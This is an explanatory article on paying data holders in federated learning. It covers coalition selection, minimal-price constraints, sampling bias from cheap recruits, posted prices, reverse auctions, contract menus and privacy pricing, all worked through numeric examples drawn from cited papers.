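Hasan (2021) assumes that when two groups merge, their joint loss never exceeds the weighted average of their separate losses. This guarantees little even where it holds. A and B together have a loss of 0.25 and C alone has 1.0, so the weighted average is 0.5. The assumption would allow all three together to have a loss of 0.5 and a gain of 150, far below the 360 that A and B can earn without C.

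The assumption can also fail when holders' data differ. Suppose two hospitals each train a model that predicts every patient's length of stay with a single number. Patients all stay 2 days at one hospital and 6 at the other, so each hospital's model is exactly right for its own patients. The average of the two models predicts 4 days, which is wrong by 2 days for everyone, so the squared-error loss rises from 0 to 4.

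The result changes if the coordinator tests the models on an equal mix of patients from both hospitals. Each hospital's own model is then right for half of the patients and wrong by 4 days for the rest, so its average loss is 8. The merged model's loss is still 4, so merging now looks like an improvement. A coordinator should therefore test on data that resemble the cases its customers will use the model for, though *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists agreeing on a test set as one of the two main difficulties in measuring each holder's contribution.

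In the 2021 procedure, where every group contributed to one shared model, the coordinator could also pay different amounts for the same final model. Suppose A and B form one group and C stays alone. Hasan's 2021 definitions give the group a gain of 360 and C a gain of 60, equal to its minimal price, so the coordinator commits 420. If all three form one group, it commits 350.

With a separate model for each coalition, as in Hasan's 2026 version, C's data affect the model of A and B only if C joins them. One number is enough to describe each coalition's benefit unless the coalitions affect each other. For example, if A and B's model competes with C's for the same customers, its benefit also depends on whether C is selling.

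### Valuing every possible group

A group of n holders can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, counting single holders. That is 7 coalitions for three holders, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. The coordinator may need to train a model for each coalition to find out what it is worth.

Hasan's 2026 experiments did this for four holders. Each of the 15 coalitions trained 25 times, because failed uploads and other chance events change the result, and the process was repeated with five different sets of holders. The 1,875 training runs took about two hours per set. At the same pace, one run after another, ten holders would take between five and six days and twenty would take about 16 years, even with this very small model. The holders would also have to train before the coordinator knew whether it could afford to pay them.

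Most of the shortcuts come from work on the Shapley value, a holder's average contribution over all the orders in which holders could join the group. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* counts one retraining per order, or 10! (about 3.6 million) for ten holders. But these orders involve only 1,023 different groups, so a coordinator that saves its results needs at most that many retrainings.

The shortcut that takes the least computation is to avoid retraining. The coordinator trains one model with all the holders, stores every update, and estimates a smaller group's model by averaging only that group's updates. The result is approximate because, after the first round, A's and B's updates start from a model that C's data have already influenced. The coordinator still has to test every rebuilt model, but that usually takes much less time than training it. It can also stop adding holders to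 a group once another one barely changes the score.

Sampling reduces the number of groups to test. *Federated Learning within Global Energy Budget over Heterogeneous Edge Accelerators* (2025) tests about three groups per holder, so about 30 for ten holders, and then fits one score per holder so that the members' scores add up as closely as possible to each group's value. Other methods sample in more elaborate ways, but *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) still describes sampling as computationally expensive at the scale of federated learning, because the number of tests grows faster than the number of holders.

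A holder's contribution also depends on who else is in the group, so no single score can capture it. Adding C to A raises the benefit from 200 to 250, but adding C to A and B leaves it at 400. Such scores may be good enough for dividing money within a group that has already formed, but they are a poor guide to which groups should form.

Hasan suggests either limiting which groups can form or assuming a structure for their value. With twenty holders and at most three members per group, there are 1,350 possible groups instead of more than a million. Alternatively, the benefit could be assumed to depend only on the total number of samples, with each extra sample adding less than the one before. A few training runs with different amounts of data would then be enough to estimate the value of every group. This assumption is reasonable when all the holders have similar data, but it fails when one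 holder has something the others lack, such as the only scans of a rare disease, because the estimate would greatly undervalue that holder.

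## Checking that the gain covers every minimal price

A coordinator can finance a coalition only if

sum of the members' minimal prices ≤ coalition gain

This is the minimal-price constraint, and the surplus is whatever the gain leaves after every minimal price. A, B and C ask for 180, 100 and 60, which gives these results:

| Coalition | Gain | Minimal prices | Surplus | Expected loss | Break-even loss |
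|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 360 | 280 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.313 |
| A and C | 215 | 240 | −25 | 0.4 | 0.364 |
| B and C | 175 | 160 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.541 |
| A, B and C | 350 | 340 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.256 |

The coordinator can't finance A and C, because their model brings in 25 less than they ask for. It can finance the other three groups.

The coordinator can afford to train with all three holders, but it should leave out C. Adding C to A and B costs 70 (a price of 60 plus 10 for communication) and doesn't lower the loss, so the surplus falls from 80 to 10. A coordinator that looks only at whether a group passes the check would treat A and B the same as A, B and C, so it also has to compare the surpluses.

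The break-even loss is the highest loss at which a group's gain still covers its prices and communication costs, and it equals 100 divided by their sum. With all three holders, the coordinator loses money if the loss turns out to be 0.257 instead of 0.25. With A and B alone, the loss can be 0.06 higher than estimated before the coordinator loses money. This margin matters because a coordinator has only estimates of the gain. In the 2026 experiments, Hasan set payments using one batch of training runs and then checked them against a separate, larger batch. Payments exceeded the available money in 3 of 92 cases. In two of these, the payments had used up a pair's entire estimated surplus, and the second estimate put the pair in deficit by about 1, compared with a total surplus of around 21 in these experiments. A coordinator should therefore keep some money in reserve, especially if it has tested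 each group only a few times.

### Why minimising the payout leaves everyone alone

In 2021 Hasan had the coordinator partition all the holders into coalitions, some of which may have only one member. The coordinator picks the partition with the smallest total gain among those in which every coalition meets the minimal-price constraint. Hasan reasoned that the gain is a cost to the coordinator, because it is money the coordinator commits to the holders.

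But Hasan also set a lone holder's gain equal to its minimal price, and so the answer is always the same:

1. In any partition that meets the constraint, each coalition's gain is at least the sum of its members' prices, so the total gain is at least the sum of everyone's prices.
2. If everyone stays alone, the total gain equals that sum, so no permitted partition has a smaller one.

There are five ways to divide A, B and C:

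| Partition | Total gain | Meets the constraint? | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 340 | Yes | 0 |
| A and B together, C alone | 420 | Yes | 80 |
| A and C together, B alone | 315 | No | −25 |
| B and C together, A alone | 355 | Yes | 15 |
| All three together | 350 | Yes | 10 |

The total gain is lowest, at 340, when every holder is alone. The minimal prices add up to 340 however the coordinator groups the holders, so the total gain is always the total surplus plus 340. Minimising the total gain therefore minimises the total surplus, which ranks the most profitable partition last.

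The 2021 objective makes more sense for a coordinator that wants one shared model from all the holders and doesn't care how they are grouped, as in the 2021 procedure. Such a coordinator wants to pay as little as possible, which means paying each holder its minimal price, so coalitions serve no purpose. In Hasan's 2026 version, each coalition trains its own model, so leaving every holder on its own means that no federated learning takes place.

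The coordinator should instead maximise the total surplus. A coordinator that could pay everyone only their minimal price would keep the whole surplus, so it would want the same partition as someone who cared about all the parties equally.

Holders can leave, however, so the most valuable partition may not last. In 2026 Hasan replaced the old objective with

maximise the total surplus over all Nash-stable partitions

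A partition is Nash-stable if no holder gains by switching to another coalition or going alone while the others stay put. For A, B and C, the best partition puts A and B in one coalition and leaves C alone, provided that the 80 is divided among A, B and the coordinator so that neither A nor B has a reason to leave.

An affordable payment scheme can also fail because it pays too little. Hasan proves this with an example in which two holders each have a surplus of 0.5 alone and a combined surplus of 100 if they join. The coordinator can afford its payments, but they would leave each holder 1 worse off for joining, so both refuse and the total surplus is 1 instead of 100. The same argument works with any number in place of 100, so there is no limit to how much surplus an affordable scheme can lose. The coordinator therefore has to check both that its payments fit within the gain and that each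 one reaches the holder's minimal price.

### Groups that form and groups that could form

In the 2021 objective, only the coalitions in the chosen partition must meet the constraint. Later in the same paper, Hasan applies a budget limit to every possible coalition, and the 2026 paper does the same. The version a coordinator needs depends on who chooses the groups.

If the coordinator assigns holders to groups and signs contracts with them, it only has to check the groups it sets up. If it publishes its payments in advance and lets holders choose, it has to be able to honour every offer. Suppose it advertises 10 above the minimal price to anyone who joins a pair:

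- A and B cost 300 and bring in 360.
- B and C cost 180 and bring in 175.
- A and C cost 260 and bring in 215.

The coordinator does well as long as A and B pair up. But if B drops out and A pairs with C, the coordinator owes 45 more than it earns.

The coordinator can meet the stronger condition even if some groups are unprofitable. For example, it can offer A and C at most 215 between them, but they want 240, so they won't form a pair and the coordinator never has to pay for that pair.

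The stronger condition takes far more checking. With twenty holders, a partition contains at most twenty coalitions, but more than a million coalitions are possible. Hasan shows that a computer can avoid testing them all if the money left after payments is submodular, meaning that a holder adds no more to a large group than to a smaller group within it. This shortcut, like estimating benefits from sample counts, works best when holders have similar data.

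### Choosing a coalition step by step

A coordinator that knows the prices and can estimate the gains can work in this order:

1. Screen out holders who lose money even alone, meaning that the benefit of a model trained only on their data doesn't cover their costs.
2. Test candidate coalitions, starting with pairs, and drop any whose gain is below the sum of its members' minimal prices.
3. Add a holder to a coalition only if the extra benefit exceeds the holder's minimal price plus any costs it adds, including costs to other members, such as longer waits for each round.
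4. Try swapping members in and out, and keep the coalition with the largest surplus.

The screening step in Hasan's 2026 paper admits only holders whose surplus alone is zero or more, which is risky. Under the 2021 rule, A, B and C all pass with a surplus of exactly zero, because each one's gain alone equals its price by definition. But if the coordinator calculates A's gain in the ordinary way, using the old model's loss of 1.2 when A's upload fails, A's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.57. A's benefit is then about 175 and its gain 150, which is 30 short of its price. The coordinator would screen out A and lose the only coalition with a large surplus.

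Something similar happened in Hasan's experiments. When each point of accuracy earned little, two of the five sets of holders failed the screen because one holder in each ran at a loss when training alone. When accuracy earned five times as much, those two sets were the only ones in which any holders did better by training together. In the other three, the best partition had every holder training alone.

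Hasan needs the screen because the coordinator in the 2026 model serves every holder, including those left alone. A coordinator that can turn a lone holder away at no cost should skip the screen, or use it only to decide which holders to test last.

The rule for adding holders can also go wrong, because the result depends on who joins first. Suppose the coordinator starts with C, the cheapest holder. Adding B raises the surplus from 0 to 15. Adding A to B and C would then raise the benefit by 200, but A costs 180 plus 25 for communication, so the coordinator turns A down and stops with a surplus of 15. It would find the pair A and B, which has a surplus of 80, only if it tested every pair or tried replacing C with A.

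When there are many holders, no shortcut is guaranteed to find the best group. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a related problem, finding the cheapest contributions that give every holder the accuracy it wants, is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always solves it. They also give a faster, approximate method whose solution costs more than the cheapest one by at most a logarithmic factor, so the gap grows slowly as the problem gets larger.

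### Spending a fixed budget

So far, the coordinator has paid for the data out of the model's earnings. Many coordinators instead have a fixed sum, such as a research grant, that they must spend before the model earns anything. They want the best model they can get for that sum.

The usual method is to score each holder, then hire in order of lowest price per point until the budget runs out. *CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this, with scores that reflect each holder's past performance. It proves that when several buyers pool their budgets, the total score of the hired holders is at least 1/(2 + r) of the best possible, where r is the highest score divided by the lowest. If the highest score is four times the lowest, the guarantee is one sixth.

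High scores don't guarantee a good group, though. Suppose the coordinator has 300 to spend on payments and scores A, B and C by the benefits of their own models, which are 200, 125 and 100. A costs 0.9 per point, B 0.8 and C 0.6. The coordinator hires the holders with the lowest cost per point first, so it takes C and B for 160 and can't afford A. The loss is 0.5, whereas hiring A and B for 280 would have given 0.25. This ranking also puts the holder with the worst connection first, because at the 2021 prices the cost per point equals the holder's upload reliability.

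Liu and colleagues deal with part of this problem by limiting how many holders the coordinator may hire from any one data source or wireless channel. On two image datasets, their methods raised the joint model's accuracy by about 57% on average over the other methods they tested.

### What a coordinator misses by recruiting only cheap holders

Hiring only cheap holders can bias the model towards their data. *JSAM* measures this effect with 100 simulated holders who charge different amounts for lost privacy. Some of the schemes it tests recruit only the 50 or 75 cheapest holders, and another selects all 100 equally often.

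When total payments were small, about 10 or less, recruiting only the cheapest holders gave up to 12% better accuracy. Spreading so little money over everyone buys very little privacy budget from each holder, so the updates arrive full of noise. The picture changed when the coordinator spent several hundred. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for three ways of spreading the photographs among the holders:

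| Holders recruited | Total paid | Similar data | Uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, equally often | 591 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.6% |
| The 75 cheapest | 471 | 76.8% | 65.6% | 43.4% |
| The 50 cheapest | 341 | 75.4% | 65.0% | 48.8% |
| *JSAM*'s own selection | 591 | 77.4% | 68.2% | 50.1% |

"Very uneven" means that each holder has photographs from at most two classes. With uneven data, leaving out the most expensive holders lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points but saved between a fifth and two fifths of the money. The last column is harder to interpret because the 75 cheapest holders did much worse than the 50 cheapest, which suggests that chance played a large part.

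*JSAM*'s own selection leaves out the most expensive holders, but the cut-off rises with spending, so the number taking part went from 27 at a total payment of 1.32 to 41 at 3.45. At high spending, its results were close to those from selecting everyone. It is sensible for any coordinator to recruit few holders when money is short and more as the budget grows.

These experiments probably understate the bias. The simulation drew each holder's price at random, so the data of holders with low prices were no different on average from anyone else's. Real prices may depend on what the data contain. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a health agency that wants to estimate a population's average weight, but people with unusual weights ask for more money to be weighed.

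They suppose that half the people would do it for nothing, a quarter want 4 dollars and a quarter want 8, and that the agency has 7 dollars per person. The agency can't afford to pay everyone 8 dollars, and if it pays everyone 4, the last quarter will refuse. If that quarter averages 100 kg and everyone else averages 70, the agency will report 70 when the true average is 77.5.

Chen and colleagues have the agency offer a choice instead:

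- a certain weighing, for $7.20
- a four-in-five chance of a weighing, for $8

People who want 8 dollars choose the second offer, and the others do at least as well with the first. The agency multiplies each weight from the second group by 5/4 to make up for the people it missed. Its estimate then averages 77.5, and it spends exactly 7 dollars per person.

This correction works only for people who have some chance of being selected. *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (2021) points out that an estimate misses the information that non-participants hold. A coordinator that never recruits expensive data holders can't correct for this afterwards by giving more weight to the others.

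Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, apply the same idea to federated learning. The coordinator pays every holder to take part in some of the rounds, and offers each one a different price. It then combines the updates that arrive like this:

new model = old model + sum of (data share / probability of taking part) × (holder's change to the model)

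A holder that joins one round in four counts four times as much in the rounds it joins. On average, the result equals what the coordinator would get if every holder took part in every round.

The drawback is that absences add noise. In the bound that Luo and colleagues derive on the model's error, each holder adds a term proportional to (1 − q) / q, where q is its probability of taking part. This ratio is 1 for a holder that joins half the rounds, 9 for one that joins a tenth of them, and 99 for one that joins a hundredth. The coordinator may therefore do best by offering a higher price to a holder with higher costs, which would otherwise take part too rarely.

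Luo and colleagues tested their prices on 40 Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, using the same budget for each pricing scheme:

| Task | Luo and colleagues' prices | Price by amount of data | Same price for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 668 s | 759 s | 871 s |
| Handwritten digits | 411 s | 1,096 s | 1,767 s |
| Handwritten letters | 1,412 s | 1,766 s | 2,645 s |

The figures are the times to reach a target accuracy. Holders took part at random under all three schemes, so the test shows that it matters how a coordinator spreads its budget. It doesn't show how much worse the model would be if the coordinator recruited only the cheap holders.

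The same bias arises when the budget is in carbon instead of money. In *Green Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client and Time Slot Scheduling*, Arputharaj, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) note that in January 2022 electricity in France and Sweden caused less than 0.05 kg of emissions per kilowatt-hour, while in Germany and Ireland the figure varied by more than 0.2 kg. A coordinator that always picks the cleanest electricity would train mostly on French and Swedish data. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore give every holder a guaranteed share of the carbon budget and adjust the weights as Luo and colleagues do. They also reserve a stretch of training for all the holders together, because the final model depends most on the holders that take part in the last rounds.

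A coordinator can still save money by using few holders at a time if it chooses them well. In *Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication Efficient Federated Learning*, Halleryd, Sinaei and colleagues (2026) used only 15% of holders in each round. The model generalised better when they picked holders for diverse and balanced data than when they selected with bias.

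## Setting prices when data holders' costs are unknown

Every calculation so far has used the holders' true minimal prices. A coordinator rarely knows these and can't rely on asking, because a holder paid according to its stated cost has a reason to exaggerate. The rule from Procaccia and colleagues, which pays each holder exactly its cost, also works only if the coordinator knows that cost.

A coordinator that doesn't know holders' costs can post a price, run an auction or offer a menu of contracts. Each method usually pays some holders more than their minimal prices. The case where the coordinator knows every cost is a useful baseline for working out how much more.

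### Prices when the coordinator knows every cost

Researchers often model this case as a Stackelberg game, in which the coordinator moves first. It calculates how the holders would respond to each possible price, then announces the price that gives it the best result.

Take the shared reward from Zhan and colleagues, which holders split in proportion to the samples they use. Suppose the reward is 100 and two holders have costs of 0.002 and 0.003 per sample:

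1. If the cheaper holder uses x samples and the other uses y, the cheaper one receives 100x / (x + y). One more sample adds 100y / (x + y)² to that.
2. Each holder adds samples until one more would cost as much as it brings in. For the cheaper holder, this means 100y / (x + y)² = 0.002. For the other, it means 100x / (x + y)² = 0.003.
3. Adding the two equations gives 100 / (x + y) = 0.005, so the total is 20,000 samples.
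4. Putting this total back into the equations gives x = 12,000 and y = 8,000.

The cheaper holder receives 60 and makes a profit of 36, while the other receives 40 and makes 16.

The holders supply 200 samples per unit of reward at any reward level, so the coordinator can now choose how large a reward to offer. Suppose the model's benefit is 100 × ln(samples), the same kind of curve that Zhan and colleagues fitted to accuracy on handwritten digits. Adding one unit to a reward of r then raises the benefit by about 100 / r. The coordinator stops at a reward of 100, because each further unit would add less than one unit of benefit.

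This is a poor bargain for a coordinator that knows both costs, since it pays 100 for work that costs the holders 48. Because the holders share one reward, the coordinator can use its knowledge only to set the size of that reward. The result also depends on the coordinator knowing the costs accurately. If the second holder's cost were 0.004, the same reward would attract 16,667 samples.

Each holder also needs to know the other's cost to work out its best contribution. Zhan and colleagues remove both requirements by having the coordinator and the holders learn from records of past payments and contributions. In their simulations, learning led to the same result as the calculation.

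### One price for everyone or one for each holder

A coordinator that knows the costs can do better by offering each holder its own price, as Luo and colleagues propose. Their coordinator pays a holder P × q, where q is the share of rounds in which it takes part. The holder's cost is c × q², so each extra round costs it more than the last. Its profit is highest when

q = P / (2c)

or when q is 1, if the formula gives more than 1.

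Suppose two holders have the same amount of data, one has a c of 10 and the other a c of 80, and the coordinator can spend 38.4. The last column adds up (1 − q) / q, the measure of noise from absences, for the two holders:

| Prices | Holder with c = 10 | Holder with c = 80 | Total paid | Noise from absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 for both | Joins every round, receives 32 | Joins 20% of rounds, receives 6.4 | 38.4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
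| 16 and 64 | Joins 80% of rounds, receives 12.8 | Joins 40% of rounds, receives 25.6 | 38.4 | 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 |

Customised prices cut the noise by more than half for the same money.

The full method also accounts for how much a holder wants the model. Strong interest lowers the holder's price, sometimes below zero, so that the holder pays to take part. In one simulated task with 40 holders, none paid when they had no interest in the model, three paid when the average interest was 4,000, and five paid when it was 80,000.

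In their Raspberry Pi tests, Luo and colleagues also timed how long each scheme took to reach a target loss. Customised prices were again faster than uniform prices and prices weighted by amount of data. Each figure is an average over 20 runs:

| Task | Budget | Customised | Weighted | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 200 | 711 s | 791 s | 903 s |
| Handwritten digits | 40 | 926 s | 1,384 s | 1,969 s |
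| Handwritten letters | 500 | 1,448 s | 1,758 s | 2,735 s |

This takes 21% to 53% less time than the uniform price. The paper's headline saving for handwritten digits is 69%, but its table of losses gives 53% and its table of accuracies gives 77%.

The holders' combined payoff was also higher than under the uniform price, by 10,839, 77,975 and 86,200 on the three tasks. These gains are far larger than the budgets, so most of them must come from the value the holders place on a better model.

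The coordinator in these tests knew every holder's cost. If it didn't, a holder could profit by lying. In the example with two holders, the one with the lower cost makes a profit of 6.4 if it is honest. If it claims a c of 80 and behaves accordingly, the coordinator splits the budget equally. The holder then receives 19.2 for joining about 35% of rounds, which costs it 1.2, so its profit is 18. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden costs are more realistic and leave them for future work.

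### Posting a price

The simplest way to handle hidden costs is to announce one price that each holder can accept or refuse. Holders whose costs are below the price accept, since that is their best choice. They don't report their costs, so they can't lie about them.

The drawback of this simplicity is that everyone gets the same amount. The lowest single price that both A and B accept is 180, so having them train together costs the coordinator 360, which is the whole gain from their model. B would have joined for 100, so B receives the entire surplus of 80. This is the information rent, the extra amount a coordinator pays because it doesn't know the minimal prices.

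A posted price also leaves the number of holders who join to chance. Suppose ten holders each have a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. A price of 1 attracts five of them on average, but exactly five only about a quarter of the time, and three or fewer 17% of the time. With 10,000 phones, the same price would almost always attract between 4,850 and 5,150. Posted prices therefore suit companies that recruit device owners better than projects with a few hospitals.

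Zheng and colleagues argue that one price for everyone may work poorly when holders value their privacy very differently, and that an attractive price is hard to set when the coordinator doesn't know those values. The coordinator could start low and raise the price until enough holders accept. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) proposes a rising uniform price for a related problem, paying users to leave their data in a model that has already learned from them. Unlike an earlier method, this doesn't require the company to estimate each user's privacy preferences. If each holder received only the price at which it accepted, everyone would have a reason to wait for a higher one. Paying everyone the final price removes most of that reason.

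*DaringFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where prices are even harder to set, because data holders arrive over time and both sides lack information.

### Letting holders bid

If a reverse auction paid winners their own bids, data holders would bid above their costs and try to guess the highest bid that would still win. The standard remedy is to pay each winner the highest bid at which it would still have won.

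Suppose four holders bid 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4, and the coordinator wants two of them. The holders that bid 0.6 and 0.8 win. Either could have bid up to 1.1 and kept its place, so both receive 1.1. If these bids are honest, nobody can gain by changing theirs:

- The holder with a cost of 0.8 receives 1.1 for any bid below 1.1. If it bids more than that, it loses its place and its profit of 0.3.
- The holder with a cost of 1.1 can win only by bidding less than 0.8. It would then receive 0.8 and lose 0.3.

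A holder's bid affects whether it wins, but not how much it receives if it does. An honest bid wins whenever the payment would be above the holder's cost and loses whenever it would be below. Zheng and colleagues rely on a more general result by the economist Roger Myerson, that honest bidding is best if a winner would still win with any lower bid and is paid the highest bid that would still have won.

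The argument assumes that holders act alone. If the holder with a cost of 1.1 agreed to bid 1.4, it would still lose, but both winners would receive 1.4 and could share the extra with it.

Choosing on price alone also treats holders as interchangeable. An auction for two of A, B and C would hire B and C and pay each of them A's bid of 180. The coordinator would spend 360 on a pair whose gain is 175. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list among the common types in federated learning, avoids this mistake by choosing the group with the largest surplus according to the bids. It picks A and B, but the payments are a problem:

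- A could have bid up to 245 before B and C, with their surplus of 15, became the better choice.
- B could have bid up to 180, at which point A and B would leave no surplus.

The coordinator therefore owes 425 and earns 360, so it loses 65 even though everyone bid honestly. This happens because A and B are each hard to replace, so each could have asked for a lot more.

Some auctions keep spending within a fixed budget. Zheng and colleagues designed one, called All-in, for holders who sell either all of their privacy budget or none of it. The coordinator ranks holders by the price they ask per unit of privacy budget. It adds the next holder as long as that holder's price is no higher than the payment budget divided by the total units bought, including the new holder's.

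Suppose A, B and C offer equal amounts of privacy budget and the coordinator has 300 to spend. It accepts C, which asks for 60 when the limit is 300, and B, which asks for 100 when the limit is 150. It rejects A, which asks for 180 when the limit is 100. C and B receive 150 each, and either would be rejected if it asked for more than that. A would be accepted only if it asked for 100 or less, and would then receive 100, which is 80 below its minimal price.

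A coordinator that knew the prices could have hired C and B for 160, so the information rent is 140. All-in always spends the whole budget, even when less money would attract the same holders.

Holders may want to quote a different price for each level of privacy, and All-in can't handle such bids. For these cases, Zheng and colleagues train neural networks to choose the winners and payments, and *Privacy as Commodity* does something similar. It sets each payment by multiplying the holder's bid by learned weights, so a holder could raise its payment by inflating its bid. To discourage this, the training penalises the network for regret, the amount a holder could have gained by misreporting. This makes misreporting less profitable in the situations the network has trained on, but doesn't guarantee that it is never profitable.

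Tang, Yu and colleagues point out in *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* that research on reverse auctions usually assumes a single buyer. In practice, several coordinators may want the same holders. A better offer from a rival is part of a holder's outside option, so it raises the holder's minimal price, and the holder would bid below that price only by mistake.

### What hidden costs add to the bill

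An appendix to *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of what an auction costs, although the paper's own method, FedUCA, pays no money. In the example, ten equally useful holders bid in each of 100 rounds. Each holder's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the coordinator draws new costs every round.

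Sorted from lowest to highest, the ten costs are evenly spaced on average. The lowest is 0.5 + 1/11, the next is 0.5 + 2/11, and so on. A coordinator that hires n holders pays each of them the lowest losing bid, so its average spending per round is

n × (0.5 + (n + 1) / 11)

A coordinator that knew the costs could pay each holder its own, which would come to 0.5n + n(n + 1) / 22. The information rent is the difference, n(n + 1) / 22. Over 100 rounds, the figures are:

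| Holders hired per round | Auction | Known costs | Information rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 59 | 9 |
| 3 | 259 | 205 | 55 |
| 5 | 523 | 386 | 136 |
| 6 | 682 | 491 | 191 |
| 8 | 1,055 | 727 | 327 |
| 9 | 1,268 | 859 | 409 |

(Rounding puts some rows out by one.)

The rent makes up 13% of the bill for one holder, 26% for five and 32% for nine. This share rises because hiring one more holder increases the payment to all the others. The sixth holder's own costs are about 105 over 100 rounds, but hiring it adds 159 to the bill.

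A posted price of 1 would attract five holders per round on average and cost 500. The auction costs 23 more but recruits exactly five in every round.

This auction can never hire all ten holders, because it pays each winner the lowest losing bid, and if everyone won there would be no losing bid. A holder that knew it would win could name any price. Yashwanth and colleagues therefore put the limit at nine holders, however much the coordinator spends.

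A coordinator can get past this limit by announcing a maximum price. If it knows that no cost exceeds 1.5 per round, it can offer all ten holders that price and pay 1,500 over 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 if it knew their costs. Hiring all ten this way would cost 232 more than hiring nine, while the tenth holder's own costs average about 141.

The example also depends on costs changing every round. If they stayed the same, the first auction would reveal them, and the coordinator could use that information to lower later payments. Holders that expected this would stop bidding honestly.

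### Offering a menu of contracts

A coordinator can also offer several contracts, each pairing an amount of work with a payment, and let each holder pick one. Contract theorists design these menus so that each type of holder prefers the contract meant for it, and its choice reveals its type.

Suppose holders come in three types, with costs of 4, 3 and 2 per unit of work. (A unit might be a thousand samples.) The coordinator wants 10, 15 and 20 units from them. It sets the payments in order, starting with the costliest type:

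1. The costliest type receives exactly its cost, 4 × 10 = 40.
2. For the next contract, the coordinator adds what the 5 extra units cost the middle type, which gives 40 + 3 × 5 = 55.
3. For the last contract, it adds what 5 more units cost the cheapest type, which gives 55 + 2 × 5 = 65.

Each type's profit under each contract is then:

| Type | 10 units for 40 | 15 units for 55 | 20 units for 65 |
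|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 4 | 0 | −5 | −15 |
| Cost of 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of 2 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

No type gains by choosing a contract meant for another, though the middle and cheapest types are each indifferent between their own contract and one other. The coordinator can break these ties by paying slightly more for the larger contracts.

The coordinator has to pay lower-cost types more than their costs because they can always take a contract meant for a higher-cost type. The middle type could take the 10-unit contract, which pays 40 and would cost it 30, so its own contract has to leave it a profit of at least 10. With one holder of each type, the coordinator pays 160 for work that costs 125, and the difference of 35 is the information rent.

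The coordinator can lower the rent by buying less work from the costliest type. If it cuts the first contract to 5 units for 20, the other payments fall to 50 and 60. The coordinator loses 5 units of work and saves 30, or 6 per unit. Of this 6, 4 covered the holder's own cost and 2 went to the other two holders as higher payments. The coordinator should therefore buy a unit from the costliest type only if it is worth at least 6, which can mean turning away a holder whose work is worth more than it costs.

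Tan, Tang and Yu (2025), in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning*, build their menus in this way. Their types differ in how much data holders have, and the work in each contract is the number of samples times the number of passes through them. To choose the amounts of work, a coordinator needs to know how common each type is, which it usually doesn't at the start. Their coordinator first treats all types as equally common, then updates these estimates after some rounds of training and proposes new contracts. The old contract stays in force unless both sides agree to change it, so holders can refuse worse terms.

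In tests on three datasets, this method gave the coordinator a higher payoff than four other methods. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives up to 45.76% and its introduction gives up to 32%.

Contracts can also specify when a holder should join. In *Carpe Diem*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose a menu of contracts that pays more for joining early, citing evidence that poor data or low participation early in training can permanently damage a model. In a trial on two image datasets, the method used up to 47.6% fewer holders and trained up to 300% faster than other incentive schemes, with similar final accuracy.

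A holder's choice from the menu reveals its type but not whether it does the work. Nguyen and colleagues note that holders may put in little effort after signing, or drop out, and that checking is costly. The menu can also lack a contract that some type will accept. If the highest-cost holders have a cost of 5 instead of 4, they will refuse every contract in the table above.

### Paying for privacy when its cost is hidden

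*JSAM* applies the same reasoning to privacy, where a holder's cost is its sensitivity c multiplied by the privacy budget ε. Each holder reports its sensitivity, and the coordinator then chooses how often to select each holder, how much privacy budget to buy from it and what to pay.

The coordinator has to buy no more ε from holders that report higher sensitivities than from those that report lower ones. Each holder's payment is

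payment = c × ε(c) + the area under ε(z) for all z above c

where ε(z) is the privacy budget the coordinator would buy if the holder reported z. The first part covers the holder's cost and the second is its information rent.

For example, suppose the coordinator buys an ε of 4 from holders that report a sensitivity of up to 1, an ε of 2 from those that report between 1 and 2, and nothing from the rest. The formula gives payments of 6 and 4. A holder with a sensitivity of 0.5 makes 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 if it is honest and 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 if it claims 1.5. A holder with a sensitivity of 1.5 makes 1 if it is honest and nothing if it claims 0.5. The coordinator could get the same result by letting holders choose between two contracts, one that pays 6 for an ε of 4 and one that pays 4 for an ε of 2.

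When it decides whom to select, the coordinator replaces each holder's sensitivity with a virtual cost:

virtual cost = c + F(c) / f(c)

Here F(c) is the share of holders with a sensitivity of c or less, and f(c) is how common sensitivities near c are. The added term corresponds to the extra 2 per unit in the menu example. Buying more from one holder means paying more to everyone with a lower sensitivity, and F(c) / f(c) measures how many of them there are for each holder with a sensitivity near c.

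In the experiments, sensitivities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. F(c) is then c and f(c) is 1, so every virtual cost is 2c. On average, half of what the coordinator pays covers holders' privacy costs and the other half is information rent.

*JSAM* includes a version in which the coordinator knows every sensitivity. When the coordinator cared most about accuracy, it spent 418 with this knowledge and 591 without it. The second figure is √2 times the first, which follows from the formula the coordinator minimises. If every price doubles, its best response is to spend 1.41 times as much and buy 0.71 times as much privacy budget from each holder, which makes the updates noisier.

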